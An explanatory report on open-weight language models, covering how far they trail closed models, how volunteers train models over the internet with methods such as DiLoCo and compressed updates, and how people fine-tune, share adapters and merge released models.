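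Competition between hosts has helped push prices down. The cheapest GPT-4-class model cost about 60 times less to use in 2026 than 45 months earlier, which means the price fell about threefold a year. However, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Customers who rent an open-weight model are also less likely to lose access to it than those who rent a closed one, because they can move to another host if theirs drops the model.

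### How far behind are open and home-run models?

Epoch AI's index puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla got a similar answer from other data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given date they manage tasks about 1.74 times as long:

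2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

For open models, Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months. If that continued, they would catch up with closed models in less than a year. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the closed model it highlights, Claude Opus 4.6, is several versions old.

An average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 entered a website coding ranking in first place, but it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional work, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

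How long frontier capability takes to reach home hardware depends on the hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A rough update can be made using Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a laptop model that scored 145 in April 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models of June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025. The frontier must have passed 145 between those two dates, which puts Qwen 8 to 22 months behind. It may be further behind in everyday work if Alibaba tuned it for the tests.

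Mozilla measures the same gap in points instead of months. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 below. Someone willing to spend $45,000 now faces almost no extra delay, because the Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open went on sale 13 days after its weights came out.

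## Could volunteers train a model together over the internet?

Groups of strangers have trained language models over ordinary internet connections. The largest has 72 billion parameters and is about as good as Meta's best open model of 2023. However, every participant in that training run needed a server with eight data centre chips. Runs that relied on consumer graphics cards have produced much smaller models.

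### Why the ordinary method fails

In ordinary data parallelism, participants with full copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. It assumes a connection of 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home, and 32-bit gradients that cross the connection twice, once on the way out and once on the way back:

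time per step = 2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

number of steps = (14.8 × 10^12 tokens) ÷ (63 × 10^6 tokens per batch) ≈ 235,000

The whole run would take about 5,000 years. More participants wouldn't shorten it, because each would still have to exchange a full set of gradients. Even at 1 gigabit per second in both directions, a step would take 12 hours and the run about 320 years.

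Memory is a second obstacle. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so each copy of V3 needs 10.7 terabytes, while a gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets participants work alone for long stretches:

1. All participants start with the same weights.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own text for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
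3. Each one calculates how far its weights have moved since the start.
4. The participants average these accumulated changes, apply the average to the shared weights and begin again.

Exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about 11. The DiLoCo paper found that doing so made the model only slightly worse.

The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies drift in different directions between exchanges. By Epoch AI's reading of a later study, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 participants need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result:

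1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it does stretch a measurement on eight participants a very long way.

### Compressing the updates

Participants can also send less in each exchange. They can round every number to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes. The 72-billion-parameter run did both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a format that keeps the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

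(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The participant stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small changes in the same direction add up until they are sent. The Covenant participants also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, which brought the data they sent to about 4,400 times less than the ordinary method requires. For V3, the same reduction would cut the 5,000 years to a little over one.

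A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids much of the remaining delay by exchanging one part of the weights at a time while training continues. With 4-bit updates, it needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Epoch AI estimates that these methods could scale up INTELLECT-1, an early internet run that used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 70% of GPT-4's training compute. With 4-bit updates and only a quarter of the changes sent, the same connections could support a model eight times larger. Because larger models also need more text, training it would take about 64 times more compute. Overlapping the exchanges with the training could double the model's size again, quadrupling the compute. Nobody has tested the whole combination at that scale, and Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail.

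### Splitting the model between participants

DiLoCo still requires every participant to have a complete copy of the model, so it doesn't solve the memory problem. SWARM, a method from 2023, gives each participant only a few layers, as in pipeline parallelism. Several participants hold the same layers, and the software sends each piece of work to whichever is available.

The participants now have to exchange intermediate results for every passage of text. This gets easier as models grow, because doubling the width of a model doubles the amount of data between layers but quadruples the arithmetic. For models of the size people have trained this way, it is still a heavy load. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the figures for Pluralis-8B, a model that the company Pluralis Research trained with outside contributors:

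4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

Sending the full data, 5,120 numbers per token, takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while the contributors' chips typically needed about 0.3 seconds to process it. Pluralis therefore designed the layers so that all 5,120 numbers can be reconstructed exactly from about 51. This cuts the transfer time about 100-fold, to roughly 0.03 seconds plus network delay.

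Participants with the same layers also have to keep their weights in sync. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across the internet because most of the work is generating answers. A participant downloads the current weights, generates answers to a set of problems and sends back the text, which is about 40 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A smaller group of machines uses the scored answers to update the weights. Participants don't have to wait for the update, since answers generated with weights two to five steps old are still useful.

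The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and collected answers from more than 800 machines. Generating the answers used four times as much compute as the training. Sending out new weights is the slow part, because 32 billion weights at 16 bits take 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second.

Training INTELLECT-2 over the internet worked, but the model may not have improved. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025) cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They can't tell whether the cause was the internet training or a more general flaw in the reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

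### What people have trained so far

The table lists the main pre-training runs and one model that Meta trained in its own data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, in FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | up to 14 approved groups, each with eight H100s | 32.7% |
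| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved groups only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | up to about 60 machines at a time, mostly with consumer cards, plus 44 of the company's own | not listed |
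| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 was a modest success. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as a small coding model that Alibaba trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, despite using almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Its developer, Nous Research, presents the run as proof that training over the internet works at that size, and says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it is now moving "from provability to performance".

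Covenant-72B is the strongest result. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it matched or beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU and two sets of school science questions, but scored lower on most of the other tests. It was trained on a little over half as much text as Llama 2 70B. The training data also differed, so the comparison is little help in judging how much training over the internet hurt the model's performance. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it seems a bit old-fashioned now.

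Covenant-72B fell well short of GPT-4. After fine-tuning, it scored 67.4% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in the same format. Compute alone may not explain the gap. By a rough estimate, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which is better than GPT-4, took only about a third more compute to pre-train than Covenant-72B. If that is right, an internet project could reach GPT-4's level without much more compute, provided it had better data, a more efficient design and much more post-training.

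The connection speeds in the Covenant report don't quite match the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues say that each exchange took 70 seconds, after 20 minutes of training, with connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed. Downloading the updates of up to 19 other participants could take another ten minutes. The participants probably had connections faster than the stated limits, since people with eight B200s would be expected to have fast internet.

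### Home computers or data centres?

The clearest case of volunteers training a model on consumer hardware is an older, smaller run. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the run took 22 days and would have taken one server with eight V100 chips more than three months. The organisers admitted only participants on an approved list, and each participant held the whole model.

Pluralis-8B is the largest recent attempt to use consumer cards. Anyone could apply to join between May and June 2026, and 330 outside machines took part over 40 days. Avraham and colleagues excluded most data centre chips to make the test harder. Fifty-five percent of the machines had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had professional cards or the L40S, a data centre card.

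Many of these machines were probably rented servers, or equipment at companies and universities, rather than home computers. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, more than most home computers have, and the median machine had 504. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing. It divided the model into seven stages and ran the first and last entirely on 24 of its own machines, which had an average peak speed of about 504 × 10^12 FLOP per second. It ran another four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 machines were equally fast, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total peak speed and outside contributors provided the rest.

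The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, which is impressive for such a mixed group of machines. But the run used little compute. Rented H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in about 22,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at $2 per hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 11 hours.

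Avraham and colleagues find that the model's training loss was only slightly higher than that of a conventional run. The conventional run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression itself affected the loss.

### Participants who leave, fail or cheat

Volunteers switch off their computers without warning. In the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each middle stage usually had about 15 machines with the same layers, so when one left, the software could send its work to another. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without human intervention.

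New machines can also harm training, because the weights they download are out of date by the time they start. Pluralis made each new machine follow the others for 500 steps before including its weights in the average. It removed any machine that failed in two of three consecutive averaging rounds.

Dishonest participants are a harder problem. Gensyn's *GPT@home* reports that volunteers cheated even on SETI@home, an unpaid project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Someone in a training run might send random numbers to collect a reward, copy another participant's work or try to damage the model.

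Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, let anyone with the hardware join and checked the updates they sent. For a sample of participants in each round, a program called a validator measured the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying the participant's update. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Training on the assigned text should help more with that text, so an update that helped less with it got a negative score. About 24 participants sent updates in a typical round, and the validator accepted about 17. It also scaled the updates so that one very large update couldn't dominate the average.

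These checks catch laziness and copying. But the validator measures only average error on small samples, so it would probably miss an update that slightly improves ordinary predictions and also plants a rare, hidden behaviour.

Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. A company server checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, and issued credentials that expired unless it renewed them. Only the company's own machines calculated the averages. Applicants tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of those addresses were admitted at some point. The rest were kept out mainly because the run was full. Pluralis decided how many people could take part and could remove anyone, though Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless.

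### What payment does

Covenant-72B was trained through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own digital currency. Validators deposit some of this currency as a stake, judge the contributions and assign the rewards. The payments attracted at least 70 participants with expensive servers over the course of the run, and new participants soon replaced those who left.

The run attracted fewer participants than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that the run exposed a serious problem with incentives, linked to token prices and hardware costs. Participants earn tokens but pay for chips in ordinary money, so a fall in the token's price can suddenly make the work unprofitable. Templar's progress report, *checkpoint one*, says the validators also sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large,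 which could leave participants out of sync.

Pluralis has a different plan for paying contributors. Each participant would hold only some of the layers, so no one could give away the complete model, and the group could charge for its use. The model would therefore not be open-weight. In the Pluralis-8B run, the company could still assemble the whole model, because it had machines in all seven stages and stored checkpoints.

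IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle graphics cards in gaming computers, with possible rewards for the owners. Microsoft may not build the system.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so the gap was closing by a factor of four each year. A gap of 1,000 would then take about five years to close:

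ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Even if the growth continues, Epoch AI estimates that internet training would take five and a half years to catch up, which points to mid-2031.

The growth may well stop before internet training catches up with the frontier. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and support runs with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, which it says leaves room for another three to six years of growth. At 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8 years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, so Epoch AI may have used the rate at which the gap closes instead of the rate at which the runs grow. If so, internet training would reach its limit while frontier runs still used about 20 times more compute.

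Growth looks slower in the first results since the forecast. Covenant-72B, already under way when the forecast was made, used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience. Twentyfold growth in a year would have required a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The frontier has also grown more slowly than fivefold a year, so the gap may not have widened much.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B, which had recently gone through a governance crisis, intended to train a much larger model with a trillion parameters. Covenant's method requires each participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 16 terabytes, so each participant would need about 90 B200s instead of eight. The project would therefore need much richer participants or a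 way to split the model among them.

### Could a crowd the size of Folding@home train GPT-4?

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Its volunteers simulate how proteins move, and many people joined during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Epoch AI takes its peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second and imagines it running for 100 days:

(2.43 × 10^18) × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

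That is one GPT-4-scale run. Gensyn's comparison of peak speeds is less favorable to volunteers. It puts GPT-4's cluster at 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second, almost three times Folding@home's peak.

Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw speed to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Each protein simulation could run on its own for hours, so a slow connection hardly mattered. If the volunteers' chips had trained a model at 24% of their raw speed, the utilisation Pluralis-8B achieved, and lost another factor of six because there were so many of them, they would have done about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of useful work, or 4% of GPT-4's compute.

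Graphics cards have improved a lot since 2020, however. Folding@home had about 280,000 of them at its peak. Suppose the same number of people joined with cards like those in the Pluralis run, which averaged roughly 290 × 10^12 FLOP per second, at the 20% utilisation of that run's middle stages:

280,000 × (290 × 10^12) × 0.20 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is again about one GPT-4-scale run, so Epoch AI's conclusion holds up on paper for a crowd with modern hardware.

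The project would probably struggle to attract enough volunteers. Folding@home reached its peak during a global emergency, with a task that almost any computer could help with, while only 612 internet addresses tried to join Pluralis-8B. Electricity would also be expensive. A card that draws 0.5 kilowatts for 100 days uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs $180 at 15 cents each, or about $50 million for 280,000 volunteers. Renting H100s for a GPT-4-scale run would cost about $30 million at $2 per hour and 40% utilisation. Volunteers willing to spend that much would do better to pool the money and rent a cluster.

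### The projects' own case

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Alexander Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, argues that cost matters much less than how good a model the network can produce, because people mostly want the best model and a popular one spreads its training cost over many users. If more compute keeps making models better, the best model will come from whoever can assemble the most compute, and he thinks an open network could assemble more than any company.

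Long's main evidence is Bitcoin, which pays people to run computers that secure its records. He estimates that these computers drew 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Volunteers had never come close to that, so he concludes that payment explains the difference. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because it compares the cost of equipment instead of the power it uses. It values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, enough for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

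Bitcoin is a weak guide to whether volunteers could train a model together. Its mining machines can't train models, and many of them are in large industrial sites rather than homes. Anyone can check a miner's result almost instantly, so the network can pay strangers without trusting them, whereas checking a training update takes substantial computing and still leaves some uncertainty.

Gensyn, which is building a network for AI computing, cites game-playing programs as a precedent. Volunteers helped Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go, play more than ten million games against itself between 2017 and 2021, and it became one of the strongest Go programs. This is a better precedent than Bitcoin because each game is a separate task that a home computer can finish and send back. Playing these games resembles reinforcement learning much more than pre-training, which suggests that volunteers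 could contribute most by generating answers for a model that someone else has already pre-trained.

The hardware exists in principle. Epoch AI counts AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centre holds less than 2% of them, and many may sit idle for long periods. Avraham and colleagues write that larger models would suit their network better, because computing grows faster than communication as models get larger. They also list drawbacks that grow with model size, such as the time a newcomer needs to download its part of the model.

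Even if all of this works, big companies can use the same methods, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any improvement quickly. The companies would also have far more chips and much faster connections between them. Internet training is therefore more likely to produce useful open models some way behind the frontier than to overtake the companies.

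## Can people improve a released model together, as they do with software?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can improve their own copy, and people have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Combining those improvements is much harder than combining changes to a program. Combining them works best when all the versions start from the same model and one team has planned the merge. Outsiders' changes seldom seem to reach the next base model, the one that others build on.

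### How weights differ from source code

A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source software can read the code, correct the faulty line and send the correction to the program's maintainers, who can see what it does before accepting it. If someone else has changed another part of the program in the meantime, a version control system such as Git usually combines the two changes automatically.

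A weight has no readable meaning by itself. Each skill depends on many weights, and most weights contribute to many skills. Ordinary training changes nearly all of them at every step, so comparing two versions shows billions of tiny differences instead of a few changed lines of code.

Two changes that work separately can also fail when combined. Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, both equal to 1, and the result should be 2. One contributor raises the first weight to 2, and another raises the second to 2. Either change alone gives the right result, but both together give 4. Averaging the two versions gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is closer but still wrong. The same problem can arise in a real model, which has long chains of such multiplications.

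### Raffel's proposal

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argued in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* that a large community should keep improving shared models. Developers normally release a model and leave it unchanged until a better one replaces it. He pointed out that if the programming language Python had stayed frozen after its first release, it would lack many widely used features and thousands of bug fixes. His plan needed updates small enough to send easily, a way to merge them, tests for proposed changes, and version numbers that show how much an update might disrupt.

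Raffel's research group also built a version control system for weights. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) explains that existing tools treat a model as one large block of data, so changing a single weight means storing the whole model again. Git-Theta stores only the weight matrices that changed, or a shorter description of the change if there is one. When two contributors have changed the same matrix, it can apply a merging method the user has chosen, such as averaging. It can list the matrices that differ between two versions, but it can't show how those differences affect the model's answers.

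Small updates and merging have since become common, but the main idea, a shared model that a community keeps improving, has not. The Marin project comes close, though outsiders there review mostly code and experiments. Companies still replace their base models with new ones of their own.

Testing is probably the hardest part of the plan, because a model can gain one skill and lose others. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on code. Its average on coding tests rose from 1.1 to 21.0, but its score on the academic test MMLU fell from 55.9 to 29.5, not far above guessing. Maintainers of a shared model would have to check every contribution for such losses, on dozens of tasks that may be unrelated to the change.

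### Fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and takes much less computing than pre-training. The K2 Team's last round of fine-tuning for its largest model used 330 billion tokens, which took about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula 6ND, or 2% of the compute for pre-training and mid-training. But the result is another 758-gigabyte model, and training needs the usual 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

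An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

new matrix = W + B × A

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m × r numbers and A has r × n, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 16. With a rank of 16 and a W of 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

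The layer sizes in *K2-Horizon* are enough to work out an adapter for the 7B model. Each of its 36 layers has seven large matrices, and their rows and columns add up to 75,776:

16 × 75,776 × 36 ≈ 43.6 million numbers

At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter takes up 87 megabytes, about 1/200 of the model's 18 gigabytes. A hundred fine-tuned copies of the full model would take up 1.8 terabytes, while one copy of the model and a hundred adapters would take up about 27 gigabytes.

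Adapters save even more during training. Full fine-tuning of this model needs about 144 gigabytes of memory. With LoRA, the fixed weights need only 2 bytes each and the adapter adds 0.7 gigabytes, for a total of just under 19 gigabytes plus intermediate results, which can fit on a good gaming card. LoRA reduces computation by only about a third, because training still has to run forwards and backwards through all the original weights.

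Adapters are the closest equivalent to a software patch, but an adapter fits only the model it was made for. If the developer releases a new base model with layers of a different size, the adapter can't be attached. If the sizes match but the weights differ, it may do nothing useful. Raffel hoped that adapters would keep working after the underlying model was trained further, which seems more likely when that training is short.

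### Merging, and why a common ancestor matters

The simplest way to merge versions of a model is to average each weight across them. Researchers call the result a model soup. The models must have the same design, and in practice they must also have started from the same trained weights.

Two models trained from different random starting points may be equally good but store their skills in different places. Suppose that in one model, position 1 of a layer responds to dates and position 2 to names, and in the other model the two are swapped. Averaging the models puts a mixture of dates and names in both positions. Copies of one trained model start with everything in the same place, and a short round of fine-tuning moves it very little, so averaging them largely avoids this mixing.

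Even copies of the same model can become too different to average well after longer training on very different texts. Shi and colleagues averaged the weights of a public base model and copies of it that they had trained on mathematics, code and educational text. The averaged model scored 39.6 across 24 tasks, better than the base model's 36.9 but worse than the 42.5 scored by the mathematics copy alone.

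The K2 Team's five versions of its largest model were better suited to merging because they all came from the same mid-training checkpoint and changed only slightly. The team trained them with reinforcement learning on web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with admitting ignorance. It then merged them using two methods developed by other researchers.

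One method, RAM, handled the weights that only some tokens use, including the experts inside the mixture-of-experts model. It averages a weight's changes only over the versions that changed it:

merged weight = base weight + (sum of the changes) ÷ (number of versions that changed it)

If the search version raises a weight by 0.010 and the other four versions leave it unchanged, ordinary averaging raises it by only 0.002, while RAM keeps the full 0.010. If two versions raise the same weight, by 0.010 and 0.006, RAM averages those two and raises it by 0.008.

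The other method, ISO-merger, handled the matrices that process every token, which all five versions had changed. A matrix stretches its input by certain amounts in certain directions. ISO-merger keeps the amounts from the base model and combines only the changes in direction, using coefficients that stop it from counting a shared change several times. This suits small changes, and the typical direction had turned by only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the version.

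| Test | Base model | Version trained for this skill | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (using tools) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Omniscience (avoiding made-up answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
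| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

The merged model beat the specialised version on four of the six skills with a direct comparison. It lost about a third of the gain on the banking test. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, which none of the five versions had been trained for.

The merging took a few minutes, but reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, with much of it running in parallel, and another 8.6 days of fine-tuning followed to close the remaining gaps. A single team chose the starting checkpoint and divided up the skills. Independent contributors could use the same arithmetic, but they would first have to agree on a base model and stay with it.

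### Training parts separately

Branch-Train-Merge combines models that have been trained for longer than a short fine-tuning run. Each group trains a copy of a base model on its own data. The software then takes a weighted average of the models' predictions for the next token. This avoids merging the models' parameters, but the user has to run several models instead of one.

FlexOlmo, from Ai2 and several universities, puts the separately trained parts into one mixture-of-experts model. It is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. The process has four steps:

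1. Everyone downloads the same public base model.
2. Each data owner makes a small mixture-of-experts model with two experts, both copied from the base. One expert and all the shared layers stay fixed, and the owner trains the other expert on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text the new expert is good at.
4. Someone collects the experts and puts the lists together to make a router. No further training is necessary, although a little on public data helps.

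The fixed expert in step 2 serves as a common reference. Each new expert learns to work with it, and therefore to some extent with the other new experts, even though they were not trained together. Before any extra router training, the combined model scored 46.7 on the 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 when the fixed expert was left out.

| Model | Average on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public base model | 36.9 |
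| Average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data, with the same compute | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data, with twice the compute | 51.5 |

With seven specialised datasets instead of three and a larger set of tests, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the base model. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 41% over the base model, but the averages above work out to 24%. Branch-Train-Merge was still better at coding, scoring 24.0 to FlexOlmo's 17.2.

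Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the base model had seen, so contributing takes fairly little computation. But the resulting model has 20 billion active parameters instead of the base model's 7 billion, so running it takes nearly three times as much computation per token.

An owner can withdraw later, since deleting an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. But sharing an expert leaks a little of the data. When the researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced the next passage almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen those documents. They advise owners of private data to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

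FlexOlmo is good evidence that separate training can work technically. It is weaker evidence that institutions would cooperate this way, because the researchers acted as all the data owners. Real hospitals or publishers would have different equipment and deadlines, and somebody would have to decide which experts to add to the model.

### What people do with released models

On Hugging Face, people usually take a base model, change it and publish the result under a new name. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models there. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 are compressed copies and 5 are fine-tuned versions. Only two of those five led to further models, though the tree reaches five generations. Merges, which would bring branches back together, are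 much rarer than other kinds of derived model.

Documentation gets worse as models are derived from other models. A derived model's description is about half as long as that of the model it came from, and about 30% of derived models include a note that software generated the description. Models also tend to list fewer languages with each generation and to drift towards English. The study relies on what uploaders wrote about their models, so it can't show whether a fine-tuned model got worse at Portuguese, for example.

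People have made many modified versions of released models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day. Many of them are copies in another format or at lower precision, which make a model easier to run but no better. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of that report, lists 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, the format for personal computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54.

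Few of these models find many users. Hugging Face (2026) estimated in its spring *State of Open Source* report that about half of all models on its site had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and that the top 200 models accounted for almost half of all downloads. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Even a good fine-tuned version may therefore attract few users if interest in the original model has faded by the time it is finished.

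### Do improvements return to the shared model?

Companies probably rarely incorporate an outsider's changed weights into their next base model, though no public count exists. They train base models themselves on their own data, and changes made to the old weights can't simply be carried over to new ones. Linåker and colleagues also found that few outsiders work on training.

Much more comes back as data, code and methods. For K2-Horizon, for example, the K2 Team took the number of layers and other dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Its reinforcement learning used practice tasks that Nvidia, Ai2 and others had published, and an open-weight model from OpenAI scored some of the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of the examples for the final fine-tuning. Both merging methods came from other groups.

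These contributions remain useful when a new base model replaces the old one, because anyone can apply a dataset or a training method to the new weights. People do improve open models together in this sense, but the collaboration is more like science, where groups publish results and others build on them, than like many programmers editing one program.

### Dependence on a few companies

Most of this activity rests on base models from a handful of companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open models and excludes derivatives that only repackage a model for local use. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were built on a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024. That was a high point, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Chinese models together accounted for 70%. A Stanford study reported by The Decoder found a similar share, 63% of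 new fine-tuned models in September 2025.

Research depends on Qwen too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that when research papers used only one family of models and it had open weights, that family was Qwen half the time.

Companies are building on these models more cautiously. For *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) spoke to several that were testing Chinese or American open-weight models, mainly to save money. The software company SmartBear was working out which tasks it could send to them. The security company Tanium was evaluating an American model and was unsure whether its customers would accept a Chinese one. An engineer at the consultancy PwC said of companies using open-weight models, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Some AI companies have gone further. According to Hugging Face, the American startup Thinking Machines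 Lab built its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on open-weight models.

If Alibaba stopped releasing models, people could keep the ones they already had and go on fine-tuning them, but the models would fall behind and their knowledge would get older. Users can move on quickly, as they did from Meta's Llama. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37% of the text that OpenRouter recorded for its leading open models. A year later, none of them was in the monthly top ten.

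Users could switch to other models because other companies kept releasing them. Mistral's models were the most popular base in early 2024, then Llama and then Qwen, so the leading supplier has changed about once a year. It would be more serious if several companies stopped releasing models at once. They release models for business reasons, which can change. Alibaba, for example, sells access to Qwen through its cloud service, and Fortune (2026) describes how a large family of derived models draws in more users. Meta moved away from open weights, then returned to them in August 2026.

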